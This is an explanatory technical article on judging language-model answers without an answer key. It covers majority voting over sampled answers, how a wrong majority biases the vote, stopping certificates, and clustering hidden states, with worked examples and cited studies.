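# Clustering hidden representations of sampled answers as a proxy for correctness

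## Judging answers without an answer key

A large language model writes text one piece at a time and usually picks each piece partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers on different runs. When researchers don't have the true answer, they sample many answers, measure how much they agree, and treat agreement as a sign of correctness. A number used in place of a check against the true answer is called a correctness proxy. The simplest proxies count matching answers in the text. Others compare the model's internal activations, the lists of numbers it computes while writing, and count answers as agreeing when their activations are close together.

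One problem in GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems, is to find the distance between two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) gives three answers from Google's PaLM-540B, one of 40 and two of 25. Suppose someone instead draws eight answers and gets 25 five times, 40 twice and 45 once. A majority vote picks the most frequent answer, here 25, and its vote share is five eighths.

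Anyone who can subtract can see that this vote is right. The 40 comes from forgetting the second stop, and the 45 from forgetting the first. Someone who cannot subtract has only the tally of five, two and one, which would look the same if five answers had forgotten the second stop. From the tally, they learn which answer this model tends to give. Whether that is also evidence about Henry's trip depends on how the model makes mistakes.

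### Why the key may be missing

Some tasks have no single right answer. A text can have many good summaries, but automatic scores mostly measure overlap with a reference text, so a good paraphrase can score poorly. Programs are easier to judge because one can run them, but someone has to write the tests first.

In other cases a check exists but takes too long. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Silence the Judge*, trained a small model on GSM8K. One pass through the training data took 768 minutes when a larger model (GPT-4o) judged every answer, and 435 minutes when a simple rule checked them. The size of that gap depends on their assumption that the judge handles two queries a second. Rules are faster, but they mostly suit tasks like mathematics, where a program can recognise a correct answer.

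Answers are hardest to judge when the question is beyond the checker's ability. *UQ* (2025) tests models on unsolved questions, which have no answer key, so it has to use a model as judge, with instructions to attempt its own partial solution first. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) notes more generally that good human supervision is difficult or impossible to get once a model is better than people at the task. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) likewise wanted a method that would work on new questions that humans might not know the answer to.

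Testing a correctness proxy still requires an answer key. Researchers typically take questions with known answers, hide the answers from the method, and then use them to score it. Applying the results to questions that nobody can check is therefore an extrapolation.

### Sampling and voting

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every possible next token $i$ a raw score $z_i$ and turns the scores into probabilities:

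$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The number $T$ is the temperature. As it approaches zero, nearly all the probability goes to the top-scoring token; raising it gives the other tokens more probability. Greedy decoding always takes the top token, so eight greedy runs would in principle give the same answer, and counting the answers would add no information. A sample is one complete response drawn at random from the model. Wang and colleagues used temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7, and for most of their models they also restricted each choice to the 40 most likely tokens.

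The samples usually contain reasoning as well as an answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) showed in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* that large models solve more problems when the prompt includes a few worked examples with the intermediate steps written out. They called this series of steps a chain of thought. At the time, researchers usually generated one chain greedily and accepted its answer.

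Wang and colleagues replaced that single chain with many, and named the method self-consistency. It starts with the same kind of prompt (for arithmetic, eight worked examples). The model then produces $m$ samples instead of one greedy response. Finally a parser discards the reasoning, keeps the final answer $a_i$ of each sample, and returns the answer that occurs most often:

$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}[a_i = a]$$

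The parser determines which answers count as the same, so a careless one makes a model's answers look more varied than they are. For arithmetic, Wang and colleagues took the first number after the words "The answer is". Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, had to make sure that 26 and 26.00 counted as one answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, counted 20 distinct "answers" from one model on a multiple-choice test with four options, but only four after removing responses that matched no option.

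In 2022, Wang and colleagues found that voting over 40 samples, averaged across ten runs, raised PaLM-540B's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K and from 35.8% to 48.3% on AQuA, a set of algebra questions. UL2-20B, a much weaker model, improved from 4.1% to 7.3% on GSM8K. Five or ten samples gave most of the improvement. They also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model gave to that response. With a correction for length, this scored 74.1% on GSM8K, no better than unweighted voting.

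Their hypothesis for why counting works was that correct lines of reasoning, however varied, agree on the final answer more often than incorrect ones do. In the example of Henry's trip, one of the printed samples subtracted 20 and 15 from 60 in a single step, while another placed the second stop at mile 45 and then subtracted 20. Both arrived at 25. Mistakes can happen at different points and lead to different numbers. But the hypothesis depends on how errors spread, and it can fail. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) points out that if the model's most likely answer is wrong, more samples only reinforce the wrong vote.

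The gains of 2022 have largely disappeared, at least on the old benchmarks. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, tested a version of the method on Google's Gemini 2.5 models in which a second model picks the most consistent answer instead of counting matching answers. On the competition problems of MATH-500, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 98% to 99.6% with 15 samples, at about fifteen times the cost. On HotpotQA, a test of questions that require combining several documents, the smaller Flash-Lite gained 0.4 points, or one of the 250 questions Loo used.

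It would be too quick to conclude that voting has stopped working, since a model that starts at 98% has almost nothing left to gain. Althoubi ran into the same trap with eight samples per question. On MATH-500, models that reason at length before answering gained 1.1 points from voting, against 3.5 for the others. Divided by the room for improvement that each group had, the two gains were equal, at about a quarter. (Reasoning did change something else: wrong answers to the same question coincided more often.)

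Majority voting still leaves plenty of room for improvement on harder questions. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) gave three open reasoning models 150 recent competition problems and took 16 samples for each. The majority vote was right 78.4% of the time, while at least one of the 16 samples was correct in 87.7% of cases. Choosing perfectly among the samples would therefore add about nine points. It could not add more because no sample contained the right answer in 57% of the cases where the vote was wrong.

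### From matching strings to comparing hidden states

Voting requires answers that can match, but free-form answers rarely match word for word even when they say the same thing. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that their method applied only when the final answer comes from a fixed set, and suggested it could extend to open-ended text given a good measure of whether two responses agree.

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, dealt with this by grouping answers by meaning. In their example, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. They measured the spread with entropy,

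$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c,$$

where $p_c$ is the probability of answer $c$. Entropy is zero when every sample gives the same answer and grows as the answers spread out. Treating the three strings as three answers gives 0.94. Merging the two that mean Paris leaves probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy drops to 0.33, which is a much fairer picture of a model that is nearly sure. To decide what to merge, Kuhn and colleagues used a smaller language model to test whether each answer, read together with the question, implies the other. Its verdicts agreed with their own hand labels 92.7% of the time on one trivia dataset and 95.5% of the time on another dataset.

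Comparing meanings still takes judgement. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of asking when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some sampled answers were "1998" and others were "1 October 1998". These agree for most purposes, but the procedure put them in separate groups and so overestimated the model's uncertainty.

A yes-or-no test of sameness is even less useful for longer outputs, because two programs can do the same job with different structures, and two decent summaries can overlap only in part. Ontalvilla, Azkune and Ormazabal (2026), in *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency*, therefore measured the distance between samples instead. They turned each sample into a vector (a list of numbers), grouped vectors that lay close together, and treated the largest group as the majority. They mostly took the vectors from a separate model made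 for comparing texts. Vectors from the generating model itself typically gave slightly worse results, often within one or two points, but these were still better than picking a sample at random.

The generating model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces one vector, called a hidden state, for each token position. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) uses Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers and 3,584 numbers in each vector. A 500-token response therefore produces 14,000 vectors, and a researcher has to choose among them. For multiple-choice questions, that study took the vector at the answer letter, about 70% of the way up the stack. Zhang and colleagues used the terminal hidden state, meaning the last-layer vector at the final token of the response.

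A common way to compare two such vectors $u$ and $v$ is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, regardless of their lengths. A clustering algorithm uses such comparisons to group vectors that are closer to one another than to the rest. A group's centroid is the average of its vectors. Latent agreement is agreement measured by how close the hidden states are, rather than by whether the answers match.

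The model already computes hidden states as it writes, so using them requires no second model. They may also carry information that the final answers lack. Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Consistency for Accurate and Coherent LLM Answer Aggregation*, reasoned that if several samples reach the same answer with very different activations, the reasoning behind that answer may be incoherent, so its votes should count for less.

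### Choosing, flagging and rewarding

Researchers use agreement in three ways, each with different requirements. The original use, choosing among samples, is the least demanding because the proxy only has to rank the candidate answers to a single question. It doesn't matter whether a vote share of five eighths is high or low compared with vote shares on other questions.

Flagging likely errors requires that comparison, since the aim is to decide whether to trust the chosen answer or send it to a person or a slower check. Wang and colleagues noticed that accuracy rose with the share of samples that gave the winning answer, and suggested using low agreement as a warning. Arana and colleagues turned this into a rule. They draw five samples, compute the entropy of the answers, and abstain or try again when it exceeds a threshold.

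The usual measure for such warnings is AUROC. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) defines it for its own scores as the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose two correct answers have vote shares of 0.9 and 0.6, and two incorrect ones have 0.7 and 0.3. The correct answer has the higher share in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. The rule of Arana and colleagues scored between 0.64 and 0.80 on four commercial models, which is useful but much less reliable than checking answers against a key.

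Rewarding samples in training is the most demanding use of a proxy for correctness. In reinforcement learning, a model's samples are scored and the model is updated to make high-scoring responses more likely. Wang and colleagues only suggested that self-consistency could generate better training data. Zhang and colleagues use agreement as the score itself. For each question, they draw eight samples and reward each one according to how close its terminal hidden state is to the centre of the group. An error in the proxy then affects more than one answer, because it changes the model that generates the next batch of samples.

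Anyone who can send a model the same question repeatedly can count its answers, but reading its hidden states requires the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Jiang and colleagues note that the developers of a closed model could apply the method to it, but everyone else has to work with open models. When Farquhar and colleagues tested GPT-4, they had no access to its hidden states or output probabilities, so they estimated entropy from counts of the sampled answers alone. Much of the published evidence on latent agreement therefore comes from fairly small open models. Jiang and colleagues used models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, and Zhang and colleagues used models of 0.6 to 4 billion.

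## What agreement between samples measures

Drawing more samples for the bike-trip problem would make its tally more precise. In the long run, each answer's share would settle at the probability $P(a)$ with which the model gives that answer. The most probable answer is the population majority, and the vote share from eight samples is an estimate of its probability:

$$\pi = \max_a P(a)$$

The true answer does not appear in this formula, so correcting a mistake in the answer key could change the model's score but not $\pi$. Agreement therefore measures how concentrated the model's answers are, regardless of whether the most common one is correct. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) compares a model that gives mixed answers, but most often the right one, with a model that gives the same wrong answer every time. Ranking the two by agreement puts the second model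 first.

Agreement can still be a useful proxy for correctness if a model's sampled answers tend to agree more on questions it gets right. The strength of that tendency varies with the model and the questions, so researchers have to measure it.

### More samples amplify the most likely answer

The classic argument for voting is the jury theorem, which Condorcet published in 1785. If jurors judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a larger jury is more likely to reach the right verdict by majority. *Certified Self-Consistency* (Cordero-Encinar and Duncan, 2025) treats voting over a model's samples as an extension of this theorem to more than two answers.

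Take a question with two possible answers and an odd number $m$ of independent samples, each right with probability $\rho$. The vote is right when more than half of the samples are:

$$\Pr(\text{vote is right}) = \sum_{k=(m+1)/2}^{m} \binom{m}{k}\rho^k(1-\rho)^{m-k}$$

| Samples | Vote is right if $\rho = 0.6$ | Vote is right if $\rho = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 15 | 79% | 21% |
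| 101 | 98% | 2% |

With more samples, the two columns approach 100% and 0%. For this reason, *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (Li and Long, 2026) calls voting a "mode amplifier", where the mode is the most probable answer.

The comparison with a jury also slightly overstates how much agreement between samples shows. Jurors are different people, and one may notice what another missed, whereas samples from one model are more like the same juror answering fifteen times. The random choices differ between runs, but anything that biases the model towards a wrong answer is present in all of them.

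With more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes, as long as each wrong answer gets fewer. *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples from GPT-3.5 on AVeriTeC, a fact-checking test with four possible verdicts. On one claim, the model gave the right verdict 67% of the time. On another, it gave the right verdict 34% of the time and one particular wrong verdict 56% of the time. With enough samples, voting gets the first claim right and the second wrong. On the second claim, voting therefore does worse than a single sample, which would be right about a third of the time.

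Most test sets contain questions of both kinds, so accuracy can rise and then fall as the number of samples grows. Chen and colleagues saw this on AVeriTeC between 2 and 1,000 samples, and reproduced it with artificial two-answer questions, some with $\rho = 0.85$ and others with $\rho = 0.4$. If half the questions are of each kind, the formula above gives an accuracy of 62.5% with one sample, 64.6% with three and 60.6% with fifteen, falling towards 50% as more are added. Accuracy falls because the easier questions soon have almost no room to improve, while the harder ones keep getting worse. Chen and colleagues could predict the best number of samples, but only after fitting their model to training questions with known answers.

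### Two sources of voting error

A vote can be wrong because the model's most probable answer is wrong, or because a small set of samples happened to favour a less probable one. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate these causes for questions with two possible answers in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. Their population-majority bias, $B$, is 1 if the model's most probable answer (the population majority) is wrong and 0 if it is right. Their finite-sample variation, $V$, is the probability that a vote over $m$ samples differs from the population majority.

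Let $U$ be the probability that the vote is wrong. If $B = 0$, the vote is wrong exactly when it differs from the population majority, so $U = V$. If $B = 1$, a vote that differs from the population majority must be right, because there are only two answers, and so $U = 1 - V$. A single formula covers both cases:

$$U = (1-B)V + B(1-V) = B + (1-2B)V$$

In the jury calculation with 15 samples, $V$ is 0.21 whether $\rho$ is 0.6 or 0.4, but the vote is wrong 21% of the time when $\rho = 0.6$ and 79% when $\rho = 0.4$.

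Finite-sample variation shrinks quickly. For the vote to differ from the population majority, the fraction of right samples has to land on the other side of one half from $\rho$ (or exactly on it). It must therefore miss its expected value by at least $|\rho - \tfrac12|$. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of independent draws strays from its expected value, then gives

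$$V \le \exp\left(-2m\left|\rho-\tfrac12\right|^2\right).$$

This bound is loose for small samples. With $\rho = 0.6$ and 15 samples, it only guarantees that $V$ is below 0.74, while the actual value is 0.21. But the bound falls exponentially with the number of samples, and with 500 it is below 0.00005.

$B$, by contrast, does not depend on $m$. Let $\alpha$ be the share of questions whose population majority is wrong, and suppose that $\rho$ is at least $\gamma$ away from one half on every question. Wang, Wang and colleagues show that the vote's error rate, averaged over the questions, differs from $\alpha$ by at most $e^{-2m\gamma^2}$. The error rate therefore converges to $\alpha$ with more sampling.

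Cordero-Encinar and Duncan tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 and found that the majority vote was right on 61.6% of questions with 10 samples and 62.2% with 100. Accuracy had almost leveled off by 10 samples, so most of the remaining errors probably occurred because the model's most likely answer was wrong, rather than because of bad luck in sampling.

#### Why the samples cannot reveal a wrong majority

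Suppose a model answers "yes" to a question 60% of the time and "no" 40% of the time. If the correct answer is "yes", then $\rho = 0.6$ and $B = 0$; if it is "no", then $\rho = 0.4$ and $B = 1$. Any given tally of sampled answers has the same probability in both cases, so no calculation from the tally can show which answer is correct, however many samples we draw.

This is why Wang, Wang and colleagues conclude that population-majority bias is generally unidentifiable without outside supervision, and why they designed their training method to address only finite-sample variation. Outside knowledge can help. For example, if a model has been right on 95% of similar questions, its population majority on a new one is probably right too, but calculating that 95% required an answer key.

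The bias is also common enough to matter, since Li and Long found that wrong answers outvoted right ones on over a quarter of MATH-500 problems for both models they tested.

#### What a certificate of self-consistency guarantees

Some researchers have used this kind of mathematics to decide when to stop sampling. For $k$ possible answers, with a gap $\delta$ between the probabilities of the top two, Cordero-Encinar and Duncan derive

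$$\Pr(\text{vote} \neq \text{population majority}) \le (k-1)\,e^{-m\delta^2/2}.$$

Drawing $m \ge \frac{2}{\delta^2}\ln\frac{k-1}{\varepsilon}$ samples is enough to keep this probability below $\varepsilon$. With four possible answers and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, that means 205 samples for a gap of 0.2 and 819 for a gap of 0.1, whether or not the leading answer is right.

Nobody knows $\delta$ in advance, so Cordero-Encinar and Duncan also propose a stopping rule that works as the samples arrive. The basic version keeps two running scores. One compares the leading answer with the runner-up, and the other compares it with all the remaining answers combined. Each score starts at 1, rises when a new sample gives the leading answer, and falls when a sample gives one of the rivals in that comparison. If the leading answer is not really ahead, the probability that a score ever reaches $1/\varepsilon$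 is at most $\varepsilon$. Sampling stops once both scores have reached that level.

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a limit of 100 samples, the rule used an average of 74.9 samples per question for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and kept the accuracy at 62.2%. It saved a quarter of the samples but corrected none of the systematic errors, because it cannot detect them.

*CITE* (2026) relaxes the condition for a certificate. Suppose the leading answer has a probability of 30%, the runner-up has 20%, and many rare answers make up the other 50%. The leader is the population majority, but the basic rule would not certify it, because the rare answers combined are more probable. *CITE* instead tests whether an answer chosen in advance is more probable than each other answer individually. The abstract describes this as "a guarantee distinct from answer correctness". The same caution applies to Cordero-Encinar and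 Duncan, who at one point call the vote "correct" when they mean that it matches the population majority.

### When a high vote share rules out a wrong majority

The samples alone cannot show that the population majority is right, but samples combined with knowledge of how the model's errors spread sometimes can. Khanbayov and Kurban make this precise. Let $a^*$ be the true answer and let $\beta$ be the probability of the most common wrong answer. They call a model's errors diffuse at level $L$, where $L \ge 1$, if

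$$\beta \le \frac{1-P(a^*)}{L}.$$

The numerator is the total probability of all wrong answers, so at level $L$ no single wrong answer has more than $1/L$ of that total.

Now suppose the population majority is wrong. It must then be the most common wrong answer, so $\pi = \beta$. The definition gives $\pi \le (1-P(a^*))/L$, and since $P(a^*)$ cannot be negative, $\pi \le 1/L$. A population majority with a share above $1/L$ must therefore be right.

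At $L = 1$, the errors may all be the same answer. For example, a model could give the right answer 5% of the time and one wrong answer 95% of the time. The threshold is 1, which no answer's share can exceed, so no level of agreement proves that an answer is correct.

At $L = 2$, the worst case is a model that is never right and splits its samples equally between two wrong answers. Neither wrong answer can get more than half of the samples, so any answer that does is right.

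At $L = 3$, the threshold drops to one third. A model might give the right answer 40% of the time and each of three wrong answers 20% of the time. The model is wrong 60% of the time, but its most common answer is provably correct because that answer's 40% share exceeds the threshold.

$L$ is hard to determine. In the bike-trip example, treat the eight samples as if they gave the exact probabilities. The right answer is 25, so the wrong answers have a total share of 3/8, and the most common of them, 40, has 2/8. That makes $L = 1.5$ and the threshold 0.67, slightly above the vote share of 0.625. An answer that passes the threshold must be correct, but the vote can also be right without passing it, as it is here. If the right answer were 40, the wrong answers would have a total share of 6/8, 25 alone would have 5/8, and $L$ would be 1.2. Both calculations use the same tally, so choosing between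 them requires knowing the right answer.

Khanbayov and Kurban suggest measuring $L$ on questions with known answers and then using the threshold on questions without them. This is reasonable if the errors on the new questions are at least as scattered as those on the old ones, but that is difficult to know when the new questions are much harder than any that people can check.

### Small samples overstate agreement

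The threshold applies to the population share $\pi$, but in practice one only has the vote share in a small sample, which is too high on average. Khanbayov and Kurban give an example with four answers whose probabilities are 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, so that $\pi = 0.5$. Two samples match with probability $0.25+0.04+0.04+0.01 = 0.34$, and the vote share is then 1. Otherwise it is 0.5. The average vote share is

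$$0.34 \times 1 + 0.66 \times 0.5 = 0.67,$$

which is 0.17 too high. With eight samples the excess is still about 0.04.

This is because the vote share belongs to whichever answer got the most votes. If the answer the model is most likely to give happens to get fewer votes than usual, another answer may overtake it, and the vote share is then that other answer's. Extra votes for any answer can therefore raise the vote share, but a shortfall for the most likely answer may not lower it by the full amount.

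Counting matching pairs avoids this. Among $m$ samples there are $m(m-1)/2$ pairs, and the fraction of pairs with the same answer has an expected value of

$$A = \sum_a P(a)^2$$

however many samples there are. In the example above it is 0.34. The tally of five, two and one contains 28 pairs, of which ten match on 25 and one matches on 40, so the pairwise agreement is 11/28, or 0.39.

Pairwise agreement is an unbiased estimate of $A$, not $\pi$, where $\pi^2 \le A \le \pi$. If $A$ were exactly 0.39, $\pi$ would be between 0.39 and 0.63. The observed vote share of 0.625 is at the top of that range, so it would be unwise to treat it as a cautious estimate of $\pi$.

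### How well agreement tracked correctness on redrawn charts

Khanbayov and Kurban used charts to measure the link between agreement and correctness, because questions about charts can have exact answers and a chart's style can vary without changing its meaning. A program generates data, draws a chart and computes the answer to a question about it, such as which bar is tallest. It then redraws the same data in other styles, changing things like the colours, fonts, gridlines and plotting library (the software that draws the chart). The right answer stays the same, so any disagreement comes from the model.

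Three open models that accept images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and InternVL2-8B, each answered 1,050 questions. They answered each question eight times with greedy decoding, once for each of eight drawings of the same data. All the variation among the eight answers comes from the drawings, so the answers are not random samples in the sense used so far. About 30% of the questions had numerical answers, for which agreement meant the share of answers within 5% of the median.

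#### How scattered the errors were

For the non-numerical questions on which the most frequent answer was wrong, the median $L$ was 1.33 for both Qwen models and 1.50 for InternVL2-8B. The corresponding thresholds are 0.75 and 0.67. For example, $L$ is 1.33 if all eight answers are wrong and six of them are the same.

A cut-off of 0.75 would be unsafe because 0.75 is the median, so about half of these questions had errors at least that concentrated. On 27% to 31% of them, $L$ was exactly 1, meaning that every wrong answer was the same, and no threshold can help there. Each estimate of $L$ is also rough, because there were only eight answers per question.

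The errors were unevenly spread across chart types, with scatter plots accounting for 150 of Qwen2.5-VL-3B's 215 wrong majority answers. On scatter plots and stacked bar charts, agreement predicted correctness less well than the probability the models gave to their own words. This fits the theory, because a model that misreads a type of chart the same way every time will give answers that agree but are wrong.

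#### How well agreement ranked the answers

Agreement distinguished correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.864 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 0.858 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 0.907 for InternVL2-8B. Replacing the vote share with pairwise agreement barely changed the AUROC, so the upward bias seems to matter much more for fixed thresholds than for ranking.

These scores are good, but the definition of a correct answer probably inflates them. Khanbayov and Kurban counted a question as correct only if more than half of the model's sampled answers were right. A non-numerical question therefore counts as an error whenever its most frequent answer gets half the votes or fewer, even if that answer is right. The 7B model's combined answer was right on 70.1% of questions, but only 64.8% met this stricter definition.

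The comparisons with other signals are more informative, since they all used the same definition. Khanbayov and Kurban also took eight random samples from each model on a single drawing, which is ordinary self-consistency. Agreement among those samples had an AUROC 0.06 to 0.16 lower than agreement across drawings, depending on the model. Agreement across drawings also beat average token log-probability on two models and tied with it on the third. Combining the two worked better than log-probability alone on all three models.

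How well agreement performs depends heavily on what varies between samples, as an accident in an earlier version of the experiment showed. A space in a folder name stopped one of the two plotting libraries from exporting images, so the program silently drew every chart with the other. On those charts, log-probability beat agreement for all three models. Changing the plotting library raised the rate of disagreement by about 10 percentage points, compared with 4 for the next most important style feature. With only one library in use, many errors no longer showed up as disagreement. Random sampling from a language model may have the same weakness, since it only exposes errors that change from one run to the next.

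### What has to be true for agreement to indicate correctness

The arguments for using agreement as a correctness proxy rely on five assumptions:

- The samples are independent. Separate runs on the same prompt meet this condition, but samples that continue from the same opening steps do not, because a mistake in those steps affects all of them. *Realized versus Population Reliability* (2026) distinguishes an answer that the model favours given the reasoning it happened to produce from one that it favours on average. If samples share their reasoning, many matching answers may be evidence only that the model favours the answer given that reasoning.

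- The right answer is the population majority. With two possible answers, each sample must be right more than half the time. With more answers, the right one only has to be more probable than each of the others.

- Wrong answers are scattered. This makes it easier for the right answer to win, and it matters even more for flagging errors, because a wrong majority can then have only a modest vote share. The scatter can also change over time, since training a model to agree with itself may concentrate its errors.

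- The question has one right answer. If several answers are acceptable, a model can be right every time and still have a low vote share. Estimates of a continuous quantity raise a related problem, because there is often no exact match to count. Khanbayov and Kurban took the median in such cases, but with more answers the median settles at the centre of what the model tends to report, which may be some distance from the truth.

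- The method for matching answers is reliable. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 45% but appears in two forms, with 25% and 20%, while one wrong answer has 35%. A parser that fails to match the two forms will hand the vote to the wrong answer. Matching too loosely causes the opposite problem, because it can merge different wrong answers into one large group. When researchers compare hidden states instead of text, the clustering algorithm has to make these decisions, using only the distances between vectors.

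## Turning samples into groups of hidden states

With text answers, a parser determines which samples agree. Two hidden states are almost never identical, so researchers have to decide how close they must be to count as agreeing. They first pick a layer and either a token position or an average over positions, then normalise the vectors and choose a measure of distance. All of these choices affect which samples count as agreeing. Researchers then sort the vectors into groups and treat the largest group as the majority.

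### Picking a layer

Although all of the model's computation feeds into the last layer, that layer's vectors may not be the best ones to cluster, because they serve to predict the next token. The model multiplies the last-layer vector by a fixed matrix to get the scores $z_i$. *LLM-based Embeddings* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sentence about a merger and another about an operation, both ending in "done". Just before that word, the model predicts similar continuations for both, so the two vectors may be close even though the sentences mean quite different things.

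Most measurements favour layers around the middle or somewhat above it. In *TokDrift* (2025), superficial rewriting of program code changed the hidden states of Qwen-32B less in the middle layers than in the last one. When Jiang and colleagues tuned the layer on labelled questions, the best one was most often halfway up. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) used labelled examples to find a direction that separates right answers from wrong ones. In five models, the best layer for this was 56% to 70% of the way up.

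The evidence from grouping samples is similar, although the task differs from finding such a direction. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *Efficient Latent Semantic Clustering for Scaling Test-Time Computation of LLMs* that middle and later layers grouped samples better than early ones, and they chose layer 16 of 32 for Llama3-8B. Adding a second layer seems hardly worthwhile, since it raised the AUROC for flagging errors from 0.865 to 0.868 at best.

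### Picking a token

Lee and colleagues take the vector at the last generated token, so they need to store only one vector per sample. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 16 methods for detecting false answers, averages the vectors over all the answer's tokens by default. Jiang and colleagues take the vector at the position just before the model writes its final answer letter.

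An average over tokens seems to summarise a text better than the last token does. *LLM-based Embeddings* compares the two on 14 tasks, such as finding related documents, using last-layer vectors. The last token scored 33.1 on average with Llama-2 and 23.9 with Qwen-3, while a weighted average over tokens scored 40.5 and 28.0. Wrapping the text in a prompt that asks for its meaning in one word raised the last-token scores to 43.6 and 41.8. This suggests the last token summarises a text mainly when the next word has to be a summary. These results may not carry over to sampled answers, because several answers to one question are much more alike than the texts in these tasks.

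At the position just before the answer, the last layer's vector determines the probabilities of the possible answers, so samples that are about to give different answers will usually have clearly different vectors. Grouping these vectors is therefore close to counting how many samples give each answer. A middle layer's vectors are less closely related to the answer, because the model has more computation to do before it writes anything.

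### How a shared direction hides the groups

Suppose six samples have vectors of length 1, pointing at 0, 5, 10, 15, 80 and 85 degrees. The first four samples agree with one another, and the last two agree on a different answer. The cosine between the vectors at 0 and 80 degrees is 0.17.

Now add the same vector, of length 5 and pointing along 0 degrees, to all six. The vector at 0 degrees becomes $(6, 0)$ and the one at 80 degrees becomes $(5.17, 0.98)$. Their cosine is now

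$$\frac{6 \times 5.17}{6 \times \sqrt{5.17^2 + 0.98^2}} = 0.98.$$

| Vectors | Cosine of 0° and 80° | Lowest cosine within a group | Highest cosine between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.17 | 0.97 | 0.42 |
| Shared vector added | 0.98 | 0.999 | 0.990 |
| Mean of the six subtracted | −0.99 | 0.92 | −0.96 |

The two groups still exist after the addition, but the gap between them has shrunk from 0.54 to 0.01. A cut-off of 0.9, which separated the original groups perfectly, now puts all six samples in one group. Subtracting the mean (centring) separates the groups again.

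Ordinary (Euclidean) distance avoids the problem, because adding the same vector to everything leaves the differences unchanged. But many researchers first scale each vector to length 1, so that a few large vectors don't dominate. For such vectors,

$$\|u-v\|^2 = 2 - 2\cos(u,v),$$

so Euclidean distance and cosine give the same ranking and have the same weakness. Centring therefore has to come before the scaling.

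Real hidden states have a large shared component, a property known as anisotropy. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports figures for GPT-2, using one average vector for each type of token. At the last layer, the mean of these vectors had a length of 379, and the vectors lay about 0.3 times that length away from it. In the early and middle layers, the ratio was around 0.8. The toy example is more extreme, at about 0.1, but samples that answer the same question probably share more than random tokens do.

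*Ablating Archetypes* (2026) reports that centring reduced the average cosine similarity between cluster centres from 0.362 to 0.002 in Pythia-160m, a small model. The worst case is Mamba, which carries a running state through the text instead of looking back at earlier tokens. *Lost in State Space* (2026) reports an average cosine similarity of 0.9999 between Mamba's final states for ten sentences on unrelated subjects, such as cats and quantum mechanics. Averaging over tokens reduced this to 0.453.

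Centring can make a unanimous group look like two opposed ones if the mean comes from that group alone. For example, if we subtract their own mean from the four agreeing samples at 0, 5, 10 and 15 degrees, the cosine between the first and last falls from 0.97 to almost −1. A mean calculated over many questions avoids this, but it doesn't remove what all answers to one question have in common.

Centring doesn't always help in practice. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) compares a model's hidden states for 169 demographic categories with survey data. Centring raised the overall correlation from 0.185 to 0.301, but lowered it within each of the three types of category where the researchers tried it. They cared about the comparisons within types, so they kept the raw vectors.

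### Finding the largest group

Ontalvilla and colleagues use agglomerative clustering. Each vector starts as its own group, and the algorithm repeatedly merges the two groups with the smallest average cosine distance (one minus the cosine) between their members. In the original toy example, the merges that group the four agreeing vectors and the other pair all happen at distances of 0.02 or less. The next merge would happen at a distance of 0.74.

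To decide where to stop, they use the silhouette score. For each sample, let $a$ be its average distance to the rest of its group and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other group. Its score is

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}.$$

The sample at 0 degrees has $a = 0.018$ and $b = 0.87$, so $s = 0.98$. Splitting the group of four into two pairs would lower the sample's score to 0.85. Ontalvilla and colleagues choose the grouping with the highest average score and return the sample nearest the centroid of the largest group in that grouping.

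The silhouette score needs at least two groups, because $b$ is undefined for a single group, so a method that relies on the score alone can never put all the samples in one group, even when they all agree. This does little harm when picking a typical answer, but it matters if the number of groups serves as a warning. The score can also lead to too few groups. *Diagnosing Unsupervised RL for Compressing Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) groups responses by how the model's uncertainty changes as it writes, and there the score was often highest for two groups where another criterion suggested three.

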